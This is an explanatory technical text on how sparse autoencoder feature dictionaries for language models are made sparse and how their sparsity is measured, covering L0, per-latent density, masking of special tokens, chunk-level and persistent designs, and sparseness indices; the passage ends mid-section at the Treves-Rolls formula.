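# Measuring sparsity in learned feature dictionaries for language models

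## What a feature dictionary is and why it is made sparse

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions, learned from data, that lets researchers reconstruct a language model's internal state by adding up a few of them. Researchers usually obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that encodes that state as many thousands of numbers, only a handful of them non-zero, and then reconstructs the state from them. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

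A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, though people also train them on the output of single components inside a layer.

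### Features as directions

Take the token "bank" in "the heron stood on the bank". Whether the word means a riverside or a lender depends on its neighbours, and a model that predicts the next word well needs that information in the vector. The same vector may also carry the facts that the token is a noun, that the text is English and that the passage is about birds. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each such property has its own fixed direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the vector is roughly a sum:

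$$x \approx \sum_j \alpha_j \phi_j$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\phi_j$ is the direction for property $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is how strongly that property is present on this token (zero for most properties). A feature is a property that the model represents this way.

The evidence for this hypothesis is good but partial. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from activation vectors, and that adding a direction to a vector often changes the model's output in the expected way. It also lists representations that straight lines describe badly, and treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

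A second hypothesis, called superposition, is that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Text has far more than 4,096 properties worth tracking, but a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition would also explain why single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains unproven for large language models, since neurons can respond this way even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

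A plane is enough to show how superposition could work, and when it would fail. Put three features into two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

$$a=(1,\,0),\qquad b=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad c=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only $a$ is present, at strength 1, the vector is $(1, 0)$. Its projection on $a$ is 1 and its projections on $b$ and $c$ are both −½, so discarding negative values gives the right answer. If $a$ and $b$ are both present, the three projections are ½, ½ and −1, and discarding the negative value leaves the right two features at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel to the zero vector and no method can recover which were present. Superposition therefore depends on features rarely occurring together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, describes the hope that language models have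 only a few features active on each token, out of a number much larger than the dimension.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to undo the superposition. The equations hardly vary from paper to paper, and those in the technical report by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, are typical (with $z$ written here for the latent activations):

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

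$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The input $x$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, where $M$ is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than $n$. Each row scores how well $x$ matches one dictionary entry, and the $M$ numbers in $b_{\text{enc}}$ shift those scores. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero and leaves the rest positive, which gives $z$, a vector of $M$ activations. The $M$ columns $d_1,\dots,d_M$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions in the dictionary. The decoder sums these directions, weighted by the activations in $z$, and adds the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

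Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make a loss small over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The function $S$ grows as $z$ becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$ relative to the reconstruction error. Some designs add another term to keep dictionary entries from becoming unused, and some omit $S$ because $\sigma$ already enforces sparsity.

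### What goes wrong without sparsity

Perfect reconstruction is easy to achieve if the dictionary doesn't have to be sparse. One way is to pick any $n$ perpendicular axes, where $n$ is the dimension of the input vector, and give the dictionary two entries per axis, one pointing each way. If the encoder uses the same directions and keeps only positive scores, the dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly. For Qwen3-8B this takes 8,192 entries, about 4,096 of which are active on any token. Every rotation of the axes works equally well, so perfect reconstruction gives no reason to think that the directions mean anything. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) restricts its formula for reconstruction error to small numbers of active entries, because reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active entries approaches $n$.

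The problem persists even when the dictionary is fixed and correct. In the plane above, the vector $(1,0)$ equals $a$, but because $a+b+c=0$, it also equals $(1+t)a + tb + tc$ for any positive $t$. All of these mixtures reconstruct the vector exactly, so only a preference for few active entries selects $a$ alone.

Dictionaries are also made sparse for a practical reason, which is that somebody has to read the result. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, uses dictionaries with between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries, of which only hundreds are active at once and need checking. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a small example in which a model drifted into Chinese after an English prompt. The team ranked the dictionary entries by how strongly they were active on the faulty response, found one associated with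 Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it during generation, after which the answer stayed in English. The example is hand-picked, but it shows the intended use, and a list of 4,000 active entries would have been much less helpful.

Sparsity is best seen as a necessary restriction on the choice of dictionary, but it does not guarantee that the dictionary is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every point in the space, so it could reconstruct every vector from a single active entry and reveal no structure. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, at realistic widths, some dictionaries always admit a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different entries on some inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, fewer than half of the entries often recur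 when the same SAE is retrained from a different random starting point.

### Four ways to impose it

The number of entries active on one token is its L0, and the designs in common use differ mainly in how they control it.

The earliest language-model SAEs used the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, together with an L1 penalty, where $S(z)$ is the sum of the activations. L1 is a stand-in for L0: its slope tells the training procedure which way to move, whereas a count is flat almost everywhere and has no useful slope. The price is that it penalises strong activations as well as numerous ones, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. (It also needs a safeguard. Halving every activation while doubling the length of every decoder column would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, so trainers usually hold the columns at length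 one.)

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on autoencoders, keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and L0 is $k$ on every token.

BatchTopK lets the number of active entries vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the scores from a batch of $B$ tokens and keep the largest $B \times k$, so $k$ fixes only the average number of active entries per token. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens activated a single entry and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, because otherwise the result for one token would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

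JumpReLU gives every entry $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on L0 itself, $S(z)=\lVert z\rVert_0$. Because L0 has no usable slope, they estimate how the average loss would change if each threshold moved a little.

TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, the first for each token and the second on average. The L1 and original JumpReLU designs control L0 through $\lambda$, and the trainer has to find the right $\lambda$ by trial and error. The relation between $\lambda$ and L0 also differs between models. To match L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used JumpReLU coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues avoid most of this search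 by penalising the squared difference between L0 and a target value, which brings JumpReLU closer to the designs that set L0 directly.

### From image patches to Gemma and Qwen

The idea is older than language models. By the 1960s, neuroscientists had proposed that brains represent the world with few active cells at a time. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on natural images and found that its elements resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers worked on the same mathematics under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. Their methods typically ran a separate optimisation for every input. An SAE replaces this optimisation with one pass through the encoder, which is less exact but takes little enough computation to use on billions of tokens.

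In 2023, two groups applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transformer language models, one led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the other by Hoagy Cunningham. Larger dictionaries soon followed, including one with 16 million entries that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

Much current work uses dictionaries that others have trained and released. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 from Google DeepMind, Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, and Qwen-Scope. For the first four, it measures L0 on its own sample of text instead of relying on the release labels.

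The releases differ in how sparse their dictionaries are. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with JumpReLU dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million entries. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* groups them by L0 into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and big (90–150), and recommends medium to most users looking for particular features. Qwen-Scope uses TopK with $k$ at 50 or 100. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and aimed for L0 values of 80 and 160 for the smallest of them. None of these numbers is based on a count of the features actually present on a token, because nobody has such a count for a real language model.

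### Latents, features and the activation matrix

Many papers use "feature" both for a property that the model represents and for an entry in the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did so in 2024, but a year later several of them, writing with McDougall, called the dictionary entries "latents" and kept "feature" for what the model is supposed to contain. In this usage, a latent consists of a decoder direction $d_i$ and an activation $z_i$ on each token. Whether a given latent corresponds to any feature is an open question.

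L0 counts active latents, and it equals the number of features present only if latents and features match one to one. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that responds to words starting with S but not to "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The feature is present in "short" even though its latent is inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, concludes that an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent. A latent that responds to every sense of "bank" may also split, in a wider dictionary, into one for river banks and another for investment banks.

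All the counts are computed from the activation matrix $Z$. To build it, we run $T$ tokens through the language model and the SAE and record each token's latent activations as one row. $Z$ has $T$ rows and $M$ columns, and $Z_{ti}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$. For a million tokens and the 65,536 latents of a Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3-8B, $Z$ has about 65.5 billion entries. With $k = 50$, only 50 million of them are non-zero, or fewer than one in a thousand.

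Even when a matrix is mostly zeros, the total number of non-zero cells doesn't show where they are. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents and a mean L0 of 50. Each latent might be active on 5% of tokens, or 50 latents might be active on every token and the other 950 on none. In the second case, the dictionary is a small dense code plus 950 unused latents. The mean count per row (token) is 50 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires counting the non-zero cells in each column (latent).

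A lower L0 is not always better. When Gao and colleagues tested how well single latents in GPT-2 dictionaries picked out known properties such as sentiment, the scores improved as $k$ rose and then got worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the latents recover real features, make sense to a reader, or take part in the model's computation.

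## Recording activations and counting them per input and per latent

An activation matrix describes how a dictionary behaves on a particular text. Before counting anything in it, a researcher has to choose the text, decide which tokens to exclude, and set the activation threshold above which a latent counts as active. A careless choice at any of these steps can badly distort the counts, though most such mistakes are detectable.

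### Choosing the text

Sparsity is usually measured on general web text similar to the SAE's training data. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of standard tests for SAEs, measures it on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from the web corpus OpenWebText, or about 4.1 million tokens. Using the same sample makes dictionaries comparable, but that sample may differ from the text a dictionary will be used on. A latent for Python code might fire on one token in a thousand in web text and on a third of the tokens in a code repository. Anyone who plans to use a dictionary on chat transcripts should measure its sparsity on chat transcripts too.

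*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) trains TopK dictionaries on OpenWebText but measures their densities on 100 million tokens of C4, another web corpus. It takes the densities of Gemma Scope latents from the public website Neuronpedia. The difference between two web corpora probably matters little for latents that fire on a large share of tokens, but it could matter a lot for rare latents.

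The sample also has to be large enough to measure rare latents. A latent with a density of one in 100,000 fires about 41 times in 4.1 million tokens. Its estimated density would typically be off by about 16% if the firings were independent, but the error can be larger because firings cluster. All 41 firings of a latent for Danish could come from one web page, so the number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens. One way to check the sample size is to split the documents randomly into two halves and compute each latent's density in both. The sample is too small for latents whose two densities differ greatly.

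Choosing a sample also means choosing a sequence length. Bussmann and colleagues cut their training text into sequences of at most 128 tokens, and the example in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens software library, uses 256. A token in a 128-token sequence has at most 127 tokens before it, so a latent that responds to several pages of context has little chance to fire. Plotting mean L0 against token position shows whether sequence length matters. If the curve is still rising or falling at the last position, longer sequences would give a different mean.

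### Special tokens and padding

For many language models, every input sequence should begin with a marker. Nothing precedes it, so its activation vector is the same each time and holds no information about the text. Bussmann and colleagues plot an L0 histogram for a BatchTopK dictionary, in which these markers form a separate peak at the far left. They consider this an advantage of the design, since a vector with little information should need few latents.

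The beginning marker can distort measurements, though, because it adds the same row to the matrix thousands of times. *SAEBench* masks it, along with end markers and padding. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, remove the first position from their training data as well. Suppose that a dictionary activates 50 latents on each ordinary token and 2,000 on the beginning marker. With 128-token sequences, including the marker would make the mean L0 about 65 rather than 50. The mistake would be visible in the density histogram as a spike at 0.78%, because every latent that fires only on the marker has a density of exactly 1/128. The spike would move if the sequence length changed.

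Padding is filler that brings the sequences in a batch to the same length, and there is no good reason to count it. If a quarter of the positions are padding, the measured density of a latent that never fires on padding falls by a quarter, while a latent that fires on every padding position appears to fire on at least 25% of tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave padding out of both the sum and the token count whenever they average over tokens in *Beyond Token Scale*. Leaving it out of only one would still give wrong averages.

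Masking special tokens is wrong when they are the subject of the analysis. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind a chat model's assistant persona, examines five boundary tokens that occur once in each sample, and a standard mask could remove them. A reasonable compromise is to mask special tokens in the main counts and report their L0 separately.

### When a latent counts as active

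Most work on SAEs counts a latent as active when its activation is above zero. Bussmann and colleagues do this, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features. This rule works because ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU all produce exact zeros.

Counting active units in other sparse codes requires a cutoff. Zennaro and Chen (2016), in *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering*, analyse a learning algorithm whose smoothed absolute-value function never returns exactly zero, so a count of non-zero entries would equal the full width on every input. They call the count "practically inadequate" for this reason and use the sum of the activations instead. Recordings from neurons raise a similar problem, and *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* counts a cell as active only if it fires more than four spikes in response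 to an image.

Even when inactive latents are exactly zero, recounting at a few small positive cutoffs is useful. A JumpReLU latent is either zero or above its threshold, so the count stays the same for every cutoff below the lowest threshold in the dictionary. A ReLU latent can take any positive value. If a ReLU dictionary has a mean L0 of 80 at a cutoff of zero and 45 at a cutoff slightly above it, nearly half of its active latents contribute almost nothing, and the figure of 80 is misleading. Any positive cutoff should apply to the activation multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder column. Otherwise, scaling the column up and the activation down by the same factor could change a latent from active to inactive without changing the reconstruction.

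When a BatchTopK dictionary selects activations across a batch, as it does in training, mean L0 equals $k$ by construction (as long as enough scores are positive), so measuring it adds no information. The count should use the fixed threshold that replaces batch selection after training. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold by averaging each batch's smallest positive activation over a number of batches. SAELens converts a BatchTopK SAE to a JumpReLU SAE when it saves it.

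With a fixed threshold, the mean L0 no longer has to equal $k$. Luo and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries with $k=20$ and measured a mean L0 of 19.0 on Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma 2 2B. Those gaps are small, but text unlike the training corpus could produce larger ones. A converted BatchTopK dictionary also applies one threshold to all its latents, whereas JumpReLU can learn a different one for each. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests this may partly explain why JumpReLU dictionaries do better at high L0.

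### From the recorded matrix to L0 and density

Storing the whole matrix wastes space. At four bytes per number, a million tokens and 65,536 latents take about 262 gigabytes. With 50 active latents per token, a list of the non-zero cells (four bytes for the latent's index and four for its activation) takes about 0.4 gigabytes. Recording each token's document and position as well lets the researcher regroup the rows later. If only the counts matter, a running total for each latent and a histogram of L0 are enough.

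Let $a_{ti}$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The L0 of a token is the sum along its row, and the density of a latent is the average down its column:

$$L_t=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_{ti},\qquad \rho_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{ti}$$

Averaging L0 over the $T$ tokens and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$\bar L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_{ti}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{ti}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i$$

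Mean L0 therefore equals the sum of all the densities, whether or not latents tend to fire together, provided that both are computed from the same tokens with the same cutoff. This makes it a good check on the code. If the densities add up to 47 and the mean L0 is 50, there is an error, perhaps a mask applied to only one of the counts.

Dividing $\bar L$ by the width $M$ gives the average density. For a Qwen-Scope dictionary with 65,536 latents and $k=50$, that is 0.076%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses 4,096 latents and $k=32$, for an average of 0.78%. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens has thirteen times the average density in the first dictionary but is close to average in the second. The text-to-speech study reports that its measured average matches 32/4,096 and treats this as confirmation that the sparsity constraint works. This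 is a fair test of the software, but every working TopK dictionary passes it, however unevenly activity is spread across its latents.

For the same reason, a density cutoff chosen for one dictionary width doesn't transfer to another. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, defines low density as under 0.1% and high density as over 0.5% for Gemma Scope. For a Llama Scope dictionary with about 131,000 latents, it divides both limits by about eight.

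*SynthSAEBench* applies the identity in the opposite direction. It sets how often each artificial feature occurs, and those probabilities determine the true L0 of the data, which is 34.

The identity also limits how many dense latents a dictionary can have. If $\bar L=50$, at most 500 latents can fire on 10% of tokens or more, because 500 densities of 0.1 already sum to 50. Within such limits, the densities can take almost any values.

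### Three matrices with the same mean

Here are three small activation patterns with eight tokens (rows) and eight latents (columns), where 1 marks an active latent:

$$
A=\left(\begin{smallmatrix}
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1
\end{smallmatrix}\right)\quad
B=\left(\begin{smallmatrix}
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
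1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0
\end{smallmatrix}\right)\quad
C=\left(\begin{smallmatrix}
1&1&1&1&1&1&1&1\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0
\end{smallmatrix}\right)
$$

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of the eight tokens | 1 each | 1 each | 8 once, 0 seven times |
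| Density of the eight latents | 1/8 each | 1 once, 0 seven times | 1/8 each |
| Mean L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In A, each token activates only its own latent. In B, one latent fires on every token and the other seven are dead on this sample. In C, the first token activates all eight latents and the other tokens activate none. Any statistic of L0 is the same for A and B because their row counts are identical. Density statistics can't distinguish A from C, which have identical column counts.

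B shows why a dictionary shouldn't be judged by L0 alone. Zennaro and Chen describe the same case, in which every input has the same single active entry. This code is as sparse as a non-empty code can be, but it contains no information about the input. To exclude such codes, sparse filtering requires few active entries per input (population sparseness), few inputs per entry (lifetime sparseness) and roughly equal total activity across entries (high dispersal). Only A meets all three conditions. Neuroscientists encountered the problem earlier. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* takes its separate criteria for inputs, units and dispersal from Willmore and Tolhurst. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* describes population and lifetime sparseness as "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes.

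Even together, the row and column counts don't determine which latents fire together. Suppose that every token activates two latents and every latent fires on two of the eight tokens. Different patterns of activation could produce these counts. The latents might form four pairs that always fire together, in which case each pair could be merged into one latent without losing information about which tokens it responds to. Or token 1 might activate latents 1 and 2, token 2 latents 2 and 3, and so on, up to token 8, which would activate latents 8 and 1.

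### What to plot

A sparsity profile needs a histogram of L0 over tokens and a histogram of density over latents. For a TopK dictionary, the L0 histogram is a single bar at $k$ and can be left out. For other designs, it is worth checking for a bar at zero (tokens with no active latent), separate peaks, and a long right tail. Separate peaks often come from a particular kind of token, as with the beginning markers, so it is useful to read some of the tokens in each peak.

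A histogram of latent densities needs a logarithmic axis, because density can range from one in a million to nearly one within the same dictionary. On a linear axis, almost every latent would fall in the first bar. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so the latents that never fired need a separate bar or a count in the caption. These latents are not necessarily dead, since they may respond to something the sample doesn't contain. The left end of the histogram is also the least reliable, because a latent that fired three times could easily have fired once or six times in a different sample.

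The text-to-speech study plots its densities this way and finds a smooth distribution with a long tail, no pile-up near zero, and no latent that stays inactive for a million tokens. The plot is much more informative about the dictionary than the average of 0.78%. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses such plots to compare SAEs with transcoders, dictionaries that predict a component's output from its input. The transcoders have fewer high-density latents and more low-density ones. The paper treats the low-density latents as a minor concern, on the grounds that methods already existed for removing them but none were known for restraining the high-density ones.

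A density histogram can obscure a small group of latents that accounts for a large share of the firing. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 50, and 60 of the latents each have a density of 0.3. Those 60 are only 0.4% of the dictionary, so their bar would be almost too short to see. But mean L0 is the sum of the densities, so they account for 60 × 0.3 = 18 of the 50 latents active on an average token, or 36%. The other 16,324 latents account for the remaining 32, with an average density of about 0.2%. Someone reading the active latents token by token would therefore see members of this small group repeatedly.

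A third plot shows what share of all activity comes from the densest latents. Its curve is the running sum of the latents' densities, sorted from densest to rarest, divided by mean L0. The curve is a straight line for matrices A and C, and for B it reaches 100% at the first latent. In the example it reaches 36% after 60 latents. If there is room for only one number, the share of mean L0 that comes from latents with a density above 10% is a good choice, and more informative than the number of such latents.

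### Tokens, chunks and documents

So far every row has been a token, but a row can also stand for a chunk of text or a whole document, and both counts then change. The most common way to combine tokens is to call a latent active on a passage if it is active on any token in it. If the latent fires on each token independently with probability $p$, it is active on a passage of $n$ tokens with probability

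$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Many Are My Names* keeps only latents that fire in a large enough share of samples. The minimum is 40% for tokens that occur once per sample. The words "you" and "I" can occur several times, so the study uses each latent's highest activation in the sample, which raises the measured firing rate. With two occurrences, a rate of 0.40 per token becomes $1-0.6^2=0.64$ per sample. To correct for this, the study raises the minimum for these words to 60%.

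The effect grows quickly with passage length. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens would be active in 72% of 128-token passages if its firings were independent. Real firings come in runs, which lowers the figure, but density per document and density per token are still different quantities. The identity still holds if L0 and density use the same rows.

Wang and colleagues change the unit that the SAE encodes. Using Qwen3.5-9B-Base and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, they have token-level SAEs that encode each token and chunk-level SAEs that encode the average of the model's activation vectors over 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. One chunk-level version reconstructs that average, a second predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, and a third does both.

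Whether a latent fires can depend on whether averaging comes before or after thresholding. For example, a latent with a threshold of 1 might score 10 on one token and 0 on the other 127 tokens of a chunk. If the SAE encodes each token first, the latent fires once, and its average over the chunk is about 0.08, which is above zero. If the averaging comes first, the score is about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the latent does not fire. Filtering out brief signals is part of the purpose of chunk-level encoding, since Wang and colleagues want latents that follow the meaning of a passage and ignore single words.

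Both kinds of SAE in the study average 128 active latents per row, but a row is a whole chunk for the chunk-level SAE and a single token for the token-level SAE. On a 128-token chunk, the chunk-level SAE therefore has about 128 activations and the token-level SAE about 16,000. L0 values are comparable only when the rows cover the same amount of text.

The choice of unit can also change a result when the latents stay the same. Wang and colleagues test whether single latents detect reasoning patterns such as backtracking, and normally score a document by the latent's highest activation on any token or chunk. When they first averaged the token-level codes within 128-token chunks and reset the detection cutoffs, recall for the BatchTopK backtracking latent fell by 31 percentage points. The rate at which it correctly ignored passages with cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 points.

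To monitor training, the study reports three quantities separately. "Effective L0" is just the number of non-zero entries per input. The empty-code rate is the share of inputs on which no latent fires, and recent inactivity is the share of latents that have not fired during the last ten million tokens. Reporting them separately is sensible because mean L0 does not determine the other two. Matrices B and C both have a mean L0 of 1, but B has seven inactive latents out of eight, while C has an empty-code rate of seven in eight. In the dictionaries that Wang and colleagues selected, the empty-code rate on validation text was zero, and recent inactivity stayed below 0.025%, or about 16 latents.

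That last figure isn't directly comparable between the two kinds of SAE. Chunks contain about 198 tokens on average, so ten million tokens give a token-level latent ten million chances to fire but a chunk-level latent only about 50,000. Low inactivity is therefore harder to achieve in a chunk-level dictionary. However, training revives latents after five million inactive tokens in every dictionary in the study, so low inactivity is partly the result of a procedure designed to produce it.

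### When activity carries over between tokens

Luo and colleagues keep the token as the unit but let latents remember. In their Persistent SAEs, the encoder produces a sparse activation $Z_{ti}$ for latent $i$ on token $t$, as in a BatchTopK SAE. Each latent also has a state $H_{ti}$, which the decoder uses in place of the activation. On every token, the state moves part of the way from its previous value towards the new activation:

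$$H_{ti}=H_{t-1,i}+(1-\gamma_i)\left(Z_{ti}-H_{t-1,i}\right)$$

The SAE learns a persistence $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. The latent's state follows the current token when $\gamma_i$ is near 0, but fades slowly when $\gamma_i$ is near 1, so it can reflect a topic over many tokens.

A Persistent SAE therefore has two L0 values: the number of latents that fire on each token and the number of non-zero entries in the state. These are about 22 and 475 on Pythia-160M, and about 23 and 560 on Gemma 2 2B. Under the update rule, a state entry that has been positive shrinks at every step but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so the second count includes entries too small to matter. Together, though, the carried-over values make up about half of the state's total magnitude on Pythia and about two thirds on Gemma.

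Comparing this SAE with an ordinary one at "L0 = 20" would be unfair, because this SAE's decoder reads more than twenty times as many numbers. Luo and colleagues therefore use a matched read budget. For every SAE, they keep only the $K$ largest entries that the decoder reads on each token, set the rest to zero, and measure reconstruction again. The table gives the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average vector. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, Temporal SAEs encourage neighbouring tokens to have similar codes, and Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) adds a dense code predicted from earlier tokens to a sparse code for new information.

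| Dictionary | Entries read, Pythia | Top 20 only, Pythia | All entries, Pythia | Entries read, Gemma | Top 20 only, Gemma | All entries, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.0 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 19.7 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 19.3 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 19.9 | 0.694 | 0.707 |
| Temporal | 19.1 | 0.922 | 0.924 | 19.9 | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| Persistent | 475.5 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 559.5 | 0.689 | 0.725 |
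| TFA | 2,660.5 | 0.238 | 0.913 | 3,677.5 | 0.294 | 0.623 |

The ordinary dictionaries also lose a little at $K=20$, because 20 is their average and some tokens use more. With 20 entries, the Persistent SAE stays within the range of the other sparse dictionaries, as Luo and colleagues say, but it falls behind BatchTopK on both models. Its small lead on Pythia depends on the extra entries. With 40 entries, its reconstruction recovers almost fully (0.931 and 0.718), so most of the several hundred non-zero states contribute almost nothing to it. TFA's sparse code also has an L0 of 20, but its reconstruction on Pythia falls from 0.913 to 0.238 when the decoder may read only 20 entries. For designs like these, a useful report gives both the number of latents that fire on each token and the number the decoder reads.

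## Choosing a sparseness index when activation strengths matter

A Persistent SAE's decoder receives several hundred non-zero entries, and L0 counts them all, though most are too small to matter. Ordinary dictionaries have a milder version of the problem. If one latent has an activation of 10 on some token and nine others have activations of 1, L0 is 10, the same as if all ten were equally strong. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) consider such counts unsuited to most practical uses for this reason, and add that noise makes them completely inappropriate. Their objection about weak activations applies to SAEs, but the one about noise hardly does, because inactive latents are exactly zero.

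A simple remedy is the effective number of active latents, the squared sum of the activations on a token divided by the sum of their squares:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ multiplied by the norm of its decoder column, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves $r_i$ unchanged. If $k$ latents are active with equal strength, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $k$, whatever that strength is. If one latent has $r_i=10$ and nine have $r_i=1$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $19^2/109\approx3.3$, so the activity is as concentrated as it would be in 3.3 equally strong latents. $N_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 1 and L0, so $N_{\text{eff}}/\text{L0}$ measures how even the strengths of the active latents are.

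Another approach is to report counts and strengths separately. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes each latent in over 600 SAEs with three numbers: how often it fires, its total activation, and its "mean dominance", which reflects its relative contribution to individual inputs. The three numbers preserve more information than any single index but are harder to compare across dictionaries.

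### The formulas

Researchers in neuroscience, signal processing and economics have developed many indices that account for activation strength. Those below all apply to a list of $n$ non-negative numbers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with mean $\bar r$.

Activity sparseness is the exception, since it still only counts. It is the fraction of entries that are inactive:

$$S_A=1-\frac{L_0}{n}$$

*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* contrasts activity sparseness with indices based on response strength. If a few units respond strongly and many respond weakly, activity sparseness is low because few units are completely inactive, but a strength-based index can be close to its maximum.

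Treves-Rolls sparseness is the squared mean divided by the mean square. Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, use it for neurons in the monkey temporal cortex:

$$a=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}=\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{n}$$

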